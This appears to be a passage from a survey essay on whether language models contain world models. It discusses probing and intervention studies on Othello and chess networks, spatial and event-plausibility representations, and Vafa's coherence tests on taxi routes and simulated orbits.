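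Chalmers also cites evidence that text conveys more about perception than one might expect. Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that language models trained on text about colours or directions arrange them in almost the same way as models that also learn from images. The version of GPT-4 that accepted images did about as well on standardised tests as the text-only version, so the images seem to have added little that mattered for those tests.

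A system might state correctly that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like. Its errors depend on which relations between things leave traces in what people write. The layout of a subway leaves many traces, but some other features of the world leave few. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), the roboticist Martial Hebert gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which depends on the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them. He considers this much more complex than predicting the next word. In the same article, Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds models of three-dimensional scenes, similarly contrasts the statistical structure of text with that of space and time.

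The home page of Ammanabrolu's PEARLS Lab likewise describes human communication as grounded in experience and real-world context. This limits the premise about low error but doesn't contradict it. A feature of the world that never affects what people write can't help a model predict text, so training on text doesn't train the model to represent it. In the bridge example, an observer who could see whether the bridge was open would have an average loss of 0.26, while an observer with only the first message couldn't get below 0.46. Factual tests such as SimpleQA, however, consist of questions whose answers people have written down, so a lack of senses is a poor explanation for models' errors on them.

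### Will training find the structure?

Even if a world model would lower the loss, training might not produce one. Chalmers's conclusion depends on good enough optimisation over a broad enough range of models. Actual training stops when the developers run out of time, money or data, and it may instead produce heuristics that work nearly as well. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* considers this outcome more likely and argues that it leaves models with a superficial understanding.

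The analogy with evolution supports both sides. It shows that a simple criterion can produce capacities it does not specify. But evolution has also produced plenty of heuristics. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, which catches enough flies for frogs to survive, though they also snap at pellets that an experimenter flicks past. Natural selection improves an animal's model of its surroundings only when the improvement helps the animal reproduce.

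Training can put little pressure on a language model to learn a particular part of the world. To take two invented figures, suppose that a subway's layout matters for one token in ten million, and that a good map would lower the loss on that token by 2. The map would then lower the average loss by only 0.0000002. But a training run on ten trillion tokens would contain a million such tokens, so the model would still have many chances to learn the map. The calculation suggests that structures that help predict many kinds of text, such as the order of events or who is speaking to whom, should be easier to learn than the layout of a small town's streets.

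Only experiments can show what models have learned from training. Experiments on Othello provide some support for the premise. So does a study described in Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), which found that activations in sufficiently large models distinguish improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy. Sorting events this way is much less than having a detailed model of them.

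### A theorem about agents

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved that some systems must contain a world model. Their paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that pursue goals in an environment. The proof makes several assumptions about that environment:

- it has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in;
- the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change;
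- the agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.

The agent must also be competent at every goal that consists of a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. This means that its probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. Under these conditions, someone who observes only the agent's choices can work out the approximate probability of every transition in the environment. The approximation is guaranteed to improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to the best possible performance.

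In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and that the agent will pull it 100 times. For each number k, the agent chooses whether to aim for at most k successes or for more than k. A perfect agent aims for more than k when k is 69 or lower, and for at most k when k is 70 or higher. An observer can tell from this switch that the lever works about 70% of the time, so the agent's behaviour contains the probability even if nobody can find the number 0.7 inside the agent.

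For a large class of agents, this strengthens the claim that an agent behaves as if it had a model to the claim that an accurate model can be extracted from its behaviour. It does not settle the case of a text predictor. A base model continues text rather than pursuing goals it is given, and it cannot observe the state of the world its text describes, since it receives only what people wrote. One could treat the text itself as the environment, with tokens as actions, but the theorem would then yield at most a model of how text continues. The next-token probabilities already provide that, and the dispute is about whether the language model contains anything more.

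Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that only has to achieve immediate, one-step goals need not contain a model of its environment. A chatbot that plans and uses tools is more like the agents in the theorem. For the theorem to apply, however, the chatbot would have to perform nearly optimally on every goal of a given length, not just on average, and existing systems make some elementary mistakes. The theorem also does not show where in a network the model is stored or whether a probe could read it.

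### From better models to fewer false statements

Even if the first three premises are true, they do not imply that a model with a better grasp of the world will say fewer false things, because text records what people believe or claim. The hidden state that helps to predict a text includes facts about the writer as well as the world. If a writer thinks that the bridge is closed, the next message is likely to be about the ferry, whether or not the writer is right.

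If seven out of ten texts that discuss whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis wrongly say that it does, an ideal predictor with no other clue about the writer will give a 70% probability to a text making that claim. If the text starts like a medical review, the probability will be much lower. To predict both kinds of text, a system may have to distinguish well-informed writers from others, and perhaps also represent which claim is true. But the better it gets at this, the more faithfully it will reproduce the mistakes of a misinformed writer. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found something like this in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that many people get wrong. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful.

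Defenders of the argument can reply that the truth is often useful for prediction. People who describe the same subway line from different starting points will mostly agree, because the same line shaped all their descriptions. A system that represents the line can predict all of these descriptions, whereas individual mistakes have less in common. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that language models may well track the truth because it helps them predict text, and that whether they do is an empirical question. The reply is weaker for misconceptions that many writers share.

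Post-training may then make the system answer as a well-informed writer would, which is consistent with Laubrock's results on negated statements. That would lower the error rate even if the representation did not improve.

Premise 4 therefore holds only if the questions depend on structure that the system has learned, which excludes questions like the date of a stranger's birthday. The system also has to use this structure when it answers, and its answers have to depend on what is true instead of which claim is most common. Finally, the old method must not have been doing better on those questions. In Chen and colleagues' example of the falling objects, the old method, a table of measurements, did do better.

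One way to defend the premise is to build it into the definition of a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines it as inaccurate internal world modelling that becomes visible to the user. This definition can help researchers specify which world an answer should be true of, such as reality or a document the user supplied. But it can't help explain falling error rates, because under it every drop in hallucinations counts as an improvement in the world model, even one that comes from a database lookup. To test whether better world models explain the drop, researchers need a measure of the world model that doesn't depend on counting the system's errors.

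## Evidence found inside models: probes and interventions

Researchers can look for a world model in a network's activations, without counting errors. They use probes to read features of the world from the activations, and interventions to test whether the network relies on those features. These methods work best on small networks trained on board games, because the true position is always available for comparison. For language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have more difficulty deciding what a probe should find and what its success means.

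### How a linear probe works

Let x be the list of activations for one position in the text at one layer. A linear probe multiplies x by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each possible answer:

p = softmax(Wx)

The probe scores each answer by multiplying the weights in that answer's row by the activations and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. In an invented example, the activations x are (2, −1, 0.5) and the probe classifies a square on a board as empty or occupied. With the weights (1, 0, 2) for "empty" and (−1, 1, 0) for "occupied", the scores are 3 and −3, so the probe gives "empty" a probability of 99.8%.

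Researchers train W on activations for which they know the right answer, without changing the language model's weights. They then test the probe on new activations. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units between the activations and the scores, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

The model computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats probing as a way to learn how a model represents and organises the information it receives. In a board game, the list of moves determines the position. If a simple probe can read the position from the activations but not from the moves, the network has computed it.

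### Why a successful probe is not enough

A 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, cited in *Before the Choice*, showed that probes can be highly accurate on properties a model does not need for its task. Suppose a network identifies the language of a sentence. If its activations retain every word, a probe could learn to detect from them whether the sentence mentions an animal, although the network's answer never depends on that.

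A probe can also succeed by learning the task on its own. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels have no meaning, a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. If a probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task, its success on the real task is more likely to come from the model.

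Another check is to train the probe on a network with random weights, which still preserves much of the information in its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) discusses theoretical results predicting that, as the number of random features grows, linear probes eventually work as well on them as on trained features. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned unless an untrained network of the same size scores much lower.

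Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines such comparisons in one formula. The floor is the best score that some simple part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 recovers 83% of the available range if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, but only 14% if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.9. Garg applied this measure to small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. On a different kind of data, which contained less information, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 while the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the representation got worse.

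Garg then re-examined four well-known studies that used probes to argue that language models represent places, Othello positions, whether statements are true, and users' demographic traits. Some of the claims held up against a baseline of what the input text reveals without the model, but the text largely accounted for others.

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers intervene. One method, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues used in 2021, is to remove the information and see whether the model behaves differently. Another is to replace it. If a probe decodes a square as black, for example, researchers change the activations until it decodes the square as white, then let the rest of the network run. The test is most convincing when they can calculate in advance which answers should change and which should stay the same, as they can with board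 games.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

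The network had eight layers and 512 activations per position. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and its only task was to predict the next move. The researchers did not give it the rules or the layout of the board, not even that B4 and C4 are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on human championship games. The championship set had about 140,000 games, including those used for testing.

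The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as most likely 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. Li's team trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have memorised.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The table shows, for each network, the lowest probe error rate across its eight layers.

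| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes did far better, but in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell objects that the activations might contain only a compressed list of moves, from which a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board by itself. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, since nonlinear probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong on that network. However, training might have made the list of moves easier for a probe to use without producing a representation of the board.

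The interventions are stronger evidence. In each test, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations step by step until the probe's output for one square switched to a different state, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. They then listed the N legal moves on the altered board, compared them with the network's N most probable moves, and counted both the illegal moves in the network's list and the legal moves missing from it.

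Changing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on the unaltered activations for earlier moves. In one case, the next layer restored the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the change from the fourth layer onwards. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions then averaged 0.12 mistakes when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered network. In another 1,000 tests, using positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have encountered these positions in training, so it must have calculated its moves from the altered squares.

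Li's team also measured how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because experts consider the whole board when choosing a move.

The championship network had the less accurate internal board, and it ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often as the other network. We would expect this if a better domain model reduces errors. But the networks learned from very different numbers and kinds of games, so the comparison can't show that the better board caused the lower error rate.

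### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes on the last layer classified 99.5% of squares correctly. With "black", "white" and "empty", they classified about 75% correctly. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 62%.

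These labels suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once it is expressed in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. The mathematics also explains why the old probes failed. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it could recover the colours even though the network never stored them in that form.

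The new labels also simplified the intervention. Each label corresponds to a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations:

new x = x + α × direction

α sets the strength of the change. The average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li's more complicated method. When the change was to erase a disc, which Li's team had not tried, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

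Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove these claims, and that she then became much more willing to accept that the network represents the board. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes work even on a single-layer Othello network.

All of these probes were trained on labelled boards, so they may have learned the board from the labels rather than found it in the model's activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They then matched the models' activations to the board without labelled examples, and report accuracies of up to 99%. The models also learned similar features of the board, which would be surprising if each relied on a different arbitrary shortcut.

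However, the network seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, only one of which needs the full board. Nanda's team compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, the middle of the game, it often had the moves right at an earlier layer. By then most squares are full and more of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. The board still mattered late in the game. Changing the network's internal board after move 30 led to an average of only 0.11 mistakes, judged against the changed board, compared with 1.99 without the change.

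### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by students in a training programme with Nanda, traces some of the steps by which the network computes the board. One unit in an early layer follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then correct it. The students conclude that the network probably adds up many such rules, each confined to a small part of the board, although they could not rule out that it also has a single compact procedure.

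They found something similar in how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For three-quarters of these patterns, a single unit in layers 4 to 6 detected the pattern almost perfectly. Other units responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares, for instance, can't be legal in the first few moves but often are later.

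Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based units by using decision trees to predict each unit's activation from the board. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is E2 mine?". In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such units with the corresponding trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units instead.

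They also switched off only the units for one pattern. On the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The units therefore affect the moves that their pattern makes legal. But in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

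These findings are consistent with the network representing the board, because the local rules in the early layers produce that representation and the rules in the later layers use it. In the comments on the students' report, one reader points out that a conventional program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and would look like a mass of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once. Working out the position move by move can take up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel, whatever it has learned.

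### What each reading predicts

If the network uses a model of the board, changing one square in that model should affect exactly the moves that depend on that square, even in positions that could never occur. Li's and Nanda's interventions confirm this with few exceptions. The network should also be able to use the model for other tasks. For example, it should need relatively few examples to learn to identify who is ahead, because it only has to count discs it already represents.

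If the network relies on local rules, removing the units for one pattern should mainly damage moves that depend on that pattern, as Singh and colleagues found. Its remaining mistakes should also be concentrated in unusual positions where the rules conflict or none applies. The students suggest studying these mistakes, and note that a simple Othello program would make none.

Mitchell adds that a collection of rules about particular squares can't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. A person who knows the rules could play on the larger board at once. The network could not, because it has no tokens for the new squares, so its failure alone would not prove her point. A fairer test would train it on a few games on the larger board and compare it with a network trained from scratch. If the original network has learned something general about lines and trapped discs, it should need many fewer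 games.

Both sets of predictions can be true of the same network. It can represent the board accurately and use that representation, while computing it with rules that occasionally fail and do not carry over to other boards. Its domain model could therefore improve either by switching from rules to a compact theory or by adding rules for rare positions. In the second case, its errors would fall gradually.

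### Chess, places and dates

Adam Karvonen extended the Othello work to chess in 2024. His network learned to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes recovered the board from its activations, and changing the board represented there changed the moves the network predicted. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a chess study by Mei and colleagues, reports similar results.

Karvonen's network also learned to estimate how skilled the players were. Weak players often make bad moves, so a network that predicts the game well has to predict those too. When Karvonen shifted the network's activations towards higher skill, it won more games. The network could therefore play better than it usually did without representing the board more accurately. Similarly, a language model might give more accurate answers if it stopped imitating misinformed writers.

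Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied the method to language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the names of places and events to the Llama-2 models, released in 2023, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates and dates. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites their result as evidence that such models develop internal world representations far richer than predicting tokens requires.

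That conclusion is too strong. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map (see the section on definitions). "Marseille" appears near "Mediterranean" more often than "Oslo" does, so a probe could recover part of the geography from such associations. Reading coordinates from the activations also does not show that the model uses them to answer questions about distances. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) adds that these tasks are so complex that it is hard to tell which statistical pattern in the data produces the map. In Othello, by contrast, the researchers generated the games and had the exact board for every move.

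### Above, below, left and right

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of space that a model builds while it reads. They wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. They gave these to Llama-3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, and trained probes to identify the relation from the model's activations.

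Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the relation is stated in the sentence, and searching the text for words like "above" would work just as well. Tehenan and colleagues ran a more interesting test of whether the model's directions for these relations have the same geometry as ordinary space. In ordinary space, "above" is the opposite of "below" and at right angles to "left", and "diagonally above and left" combines "above" with "left".

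They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For four diagonal relations, they added the directions of the two simple relations and compared the sum with the direction of the diagonal one. The average similarity was 0.40 (an angle of 67 degrees) in the model's full set of activations and 0.99 (6 degrees) after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions in which the examples varied most. Similarity was also higher in the reduced space for opposites. After the researchers reversed one of the two directions, the similarity between "in front" and "behind" was 0.11 in the full activations and 0.995 in the reduced space, where the two were nearly perfect opposites.

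A representation of space might well occupy a small part of the activations, with the rest representing other things, such as grammar and the objects named. If so, it is reasonable to leave out the other dimensions. But the fit then depends on the researchers' choice of dimensions, and high similarities arise more easily by chance in a few dimensions than in thousands.

Tehenan's team also added the direction for a relation to the model's activations and checked whether its answer contained the matching word. They report evidence that the model uses these directions. But a change that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the same test. In the Othello experiments, altering one square had consequences for other squares that the researchers could check. A comparable test here would move the cup above the table and then ask about a book to the left of the cup. Tehenan's study also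 covers only fixed positions, without distances or movement.

### Possible and impossible events

The 85% figure in the section on prediction comes from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models distinguish what could happen from what could not. The study used four categories of events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, doing it with snow is improbable, doing it with fire is impossible, and "chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because it does not describe an event.

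They worked with pairs of sentences that differ only in category. For each pair, they recorded the model's activations at the final full stop and subtracted one list from the other. The average of these differences over n pairs is a direction:

v = (1/n) × Σ (activations for sentence A − activations for sentence B)

where A might stand for the improbable sentences and B for the impossible ones. To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by v, number by number, and added up the products. The sentence with the higher total counted as the improbable one. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reported accuracy of about 85% is well above chance but still leaves roughly one pair in seven wrong.

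Lepori and colleagues tested eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of OLMo-2 with 13 billion weights. They compared their method with the simpler one of classifying sentences by the probability the model assigns to them. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

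Several features of the design make shortcuts less likely. The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which estimated that sentences in all four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text. People in that study rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely but still told them apart, so a general sense of likelihood would not be enough to separate these two categories. Lepori's team also applied their directions to sentences from other experiments. Some described biological rather than physical impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. Others were pairs that used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so the words alone could not distinguish them.

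People were also more likely to disagree about which category a sentence belonged to when it lay between two categories in the model's activations. This suggests that the model represents gradations between the four categories, though it may have learned them from how people write about unusual events.

A model can sort events without being able to explain them. It could classify "baking a cake inside a freezer" as impossible without representing heat or what it does to batter. Lepori's team offer only preliminary evidence that changing the directions affects what the models write. They measured how well activations separate events but did not test whether models with clearer separations make fewer false statements.

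### Worlds described in the prompt

Research from 2026 focuses more on whether models use what they represent. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with small invented worlds. The researchers assign fruits to the points of a graph and take a random walk along its connections. The model reads the list of fruits visited, then has to do a different task on the same graph. Because the arrangement is new, the model can't have memorised it in training and has to infer it from the list.

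The researchers use linear probes to find the graph in the activations, and they use interventions to test whether the predictions depend on it. They report that worked examples in the prompt lead models to use this representation. This agrees with Laubrock's finding that a base model can represent whether a statement is true without using that information in its answer. A better prompt could therefore reduce errors even if the world model stayed the same.

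*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of dimensions in which a model arranges concepts while it works out an answer from examples. Intervening on these dimensions, or on the relations between concepts within them, affected the model's final prediction.

Such experiments require access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have when a developer keeps the weights private. The largest model in Lepori's study has 13 billion weights and Tehenan's has three billion, so applying their results to the much larger models behind the leading chatbots is an extrapolation. Larger models may well have better representations, as they did in Lepori's study, but they also have more capacity for memorised text and local rules.

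### Which conditions each result meets

The four conditions for a world model were that a structure in the network matches the domain, that the network uses this structure, that the structure gives correct answers to new questions, and that it is coherent. The results meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Result | Matches the domain | Used by the network | Works on new questions | Coherent |
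|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Yes | Yes, shown by interventions | Yes, on new games and impossible positions; other board sizes untested | Partly |
| Chess | Yes | Yes, shown by interventions | Yes, on new games | Not established |
| Places and dates | Roughly | Not shown by probes alone | Not established | Not established |
| Spatial relations | Yes, in a reduced space | Some evidence | Partly, for diagonal relations | Partly, in a reduced space |
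| Possible and impossible events | Only as categories | Preliminary evidence | Yes, on sentences from other experiments | Not established |

Othello is the only one of these cases with strong evidence on the first three conditions and at least some on the fourth. Even there, high accuracy on single squares does not guarantee a coherent board. If a probe gets 99.5% of squares right and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 right only 73% of the time (0.995⁶⁴). Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but Nanda's team found that the network failed to represent the whole board correctly more often towards the end of the game.

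A board with a wrong square may still be coherent, since it could be a position from another game. The usual probes can't settle whether the board is coherent because they treat each square separately. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, and that a collection of separate probes leaves out this structure. A network might represent "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" as two unrelated facts, or it might combine a representation of the square with a representation of who holds it. Combining them would make it easier for the network to apply what it has learned about one square to another.

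## Tests of whether a learned map is coherent

A network can give correct directions for thousands of trips even if no single street map is consistent with all its answers. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues developed tests that detect this inconsistency by comparing a network's answers with one another.

### Two routes to the same junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with domains that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In a town, the states are junctions, and the rule specifies which junction, if any, a driver reaches by going north, east, south or west. In a board game, the states are positions and the rule covers the legal moves.

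The tests rely on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Applied to a town, it means that two routes ending at the same junction must allow the same continuations. If the routes end at different junctions, at least one continuation must be possible after one route but not after the other. In the nine-junction town, A–B–E and A–D–E both end at E, so any directions that work after one route also work after the other.

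Sometimes the difference between two junctions shows only after several steps. In a larger grid with five rows, drivers in the middle of the second and third rows can both go in all four directions, but only the driver in the third row can go north twice. A test that checks only the next turn would miss a network that confuses the two junctions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that makes no mistakes about which next steps are legal has recovered the whole automaton. Near-perfect accuracy is much weaker evidence of this. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. For a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game, every column would be a legal choice in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

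### Compression and distinction

The theorem leads to two measures. For both, a network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which Vafa's team set at 1%.

The compression test uses pairs of routes that end in the same state. For each pair, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first route and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

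Distinction concerns routes that end in different states. Let T be the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first route but not the second, and let M be the set that the network treats this way. Then

recall = share of T that the network accepts only after the first route

precision = share of M that is really possible only after the first route

If T contains four continuations and the network handles three correctly, recall is 75%. If M contains five continuations and three of them are also in T, precision is 60%. The random Connect Four program has a recall of zero because it accepts the same moves in every position.

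Compression is a strict measure. If a network treated each continuation consistently 97.7% of the time, and its inconsistencies were independent, it would pass all 30 checks for only about half of the pairs.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa's team used records of where taxis in Manhattan picked up and dropped off passengers, together with a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route:

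- shortest paths between two intersections;
- "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic;
- random walks, which wander through the streets.

The researchers then tested the networks on pairs of start and destination that did not occur in training. In the table, a detour means that they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

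| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
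| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The networks did very well by the usual standards, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. But all three often accepted different continuations after two routes that led to the same place.

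The distinction scores are partly unfair to the networks trained on shortest paths. Even with a perfect map, a network that has learned to give only the shortest route should assign very little probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts this as rejecting the turn. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the best route from an intersection to the destination does not depend on how the driver reached the intersection.

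Vafa and colleagues made the problem visible by drawing a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network produced between randomly chosen intersections. Their program added a false street only when no real street fitted the route. The resulting map contains streets that could not exist. Some are labelled as leaving an intersection to the north-west but run east, and others would need flyovers.

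About 20% of these routes were invalid, so the team also tested whether occasional errors could explain the false streets. They changed one direction in 20% of a set of correct routes and drew a second map from the set, which looked much more like Manhattan. Single errors therefore do not explain the false streets. The first drawing still does not prove that the network stores these streets, because a network with a good map that sometimes lost track of its position could also produce routes that make the program draw false streets.

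The detours tested whether the networks could continue a trip from an unexpected place. They did not close any streets, so the networks did not have to revise a map. The shortest-path examples averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

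Random walks probably gave better maps because they reach the same intersection in many ways and include turns that an efficient route would not. Shortest paths contain no examples of what follows a wrong turn. The random-walk set was also the largest, which may have helped, but the noisy shortest paths suggest that quantity was not the main reason. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had 17 times as many weights as the one trained on plain shortest paths and was trained on eleven times as many routes, yet it scored lower on compression and handled detours less well.

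The two Othello networks trained by Kenneth Li and colleagues show the same contrast. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression, compared with 0% for the one trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with only 5% of the championship network's. Training on next moves can therefore produce a nearly coherent model of a small domain, at least with 20 million varied games. The championship network also had the less accurate internal board when Li's team probed it, so two quite different methods gave the same ranking of the networks.

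### Planets without gravity

A coherent model should also help with new tasks. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that people make this transition from good predictions to world models "all the time", and that his team wanted to know whether AI had made it too.

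Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

They then gave the network a small amount of training on a new task and examined how it generalised. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed few examples to predict the force on a planet, which follows from the masses and the distance:

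force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

After training on the forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, the network predicted the other forces poorly. The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One formula ignored distance and depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

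The team also tested five kinds of network on Othello. A network that represents the board should quickly learn to tell which player has more discs, or whether Black has more in the top half than in the bottom half. Training on Othello games gave the transformer no advantage on the general measures of this ability. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, while an untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Across the networks, however, those that scored better on these measures also tended to do better on tasks such as counting discs.

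When Vafa and colleagues trained some of the networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all their original training rewarded. This is compatible with the successful interventions on Othello networks, which tested whether a network uses the board to choose legal moves, not whether it uses the board to learn another task.

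### Changing the input or the training objective

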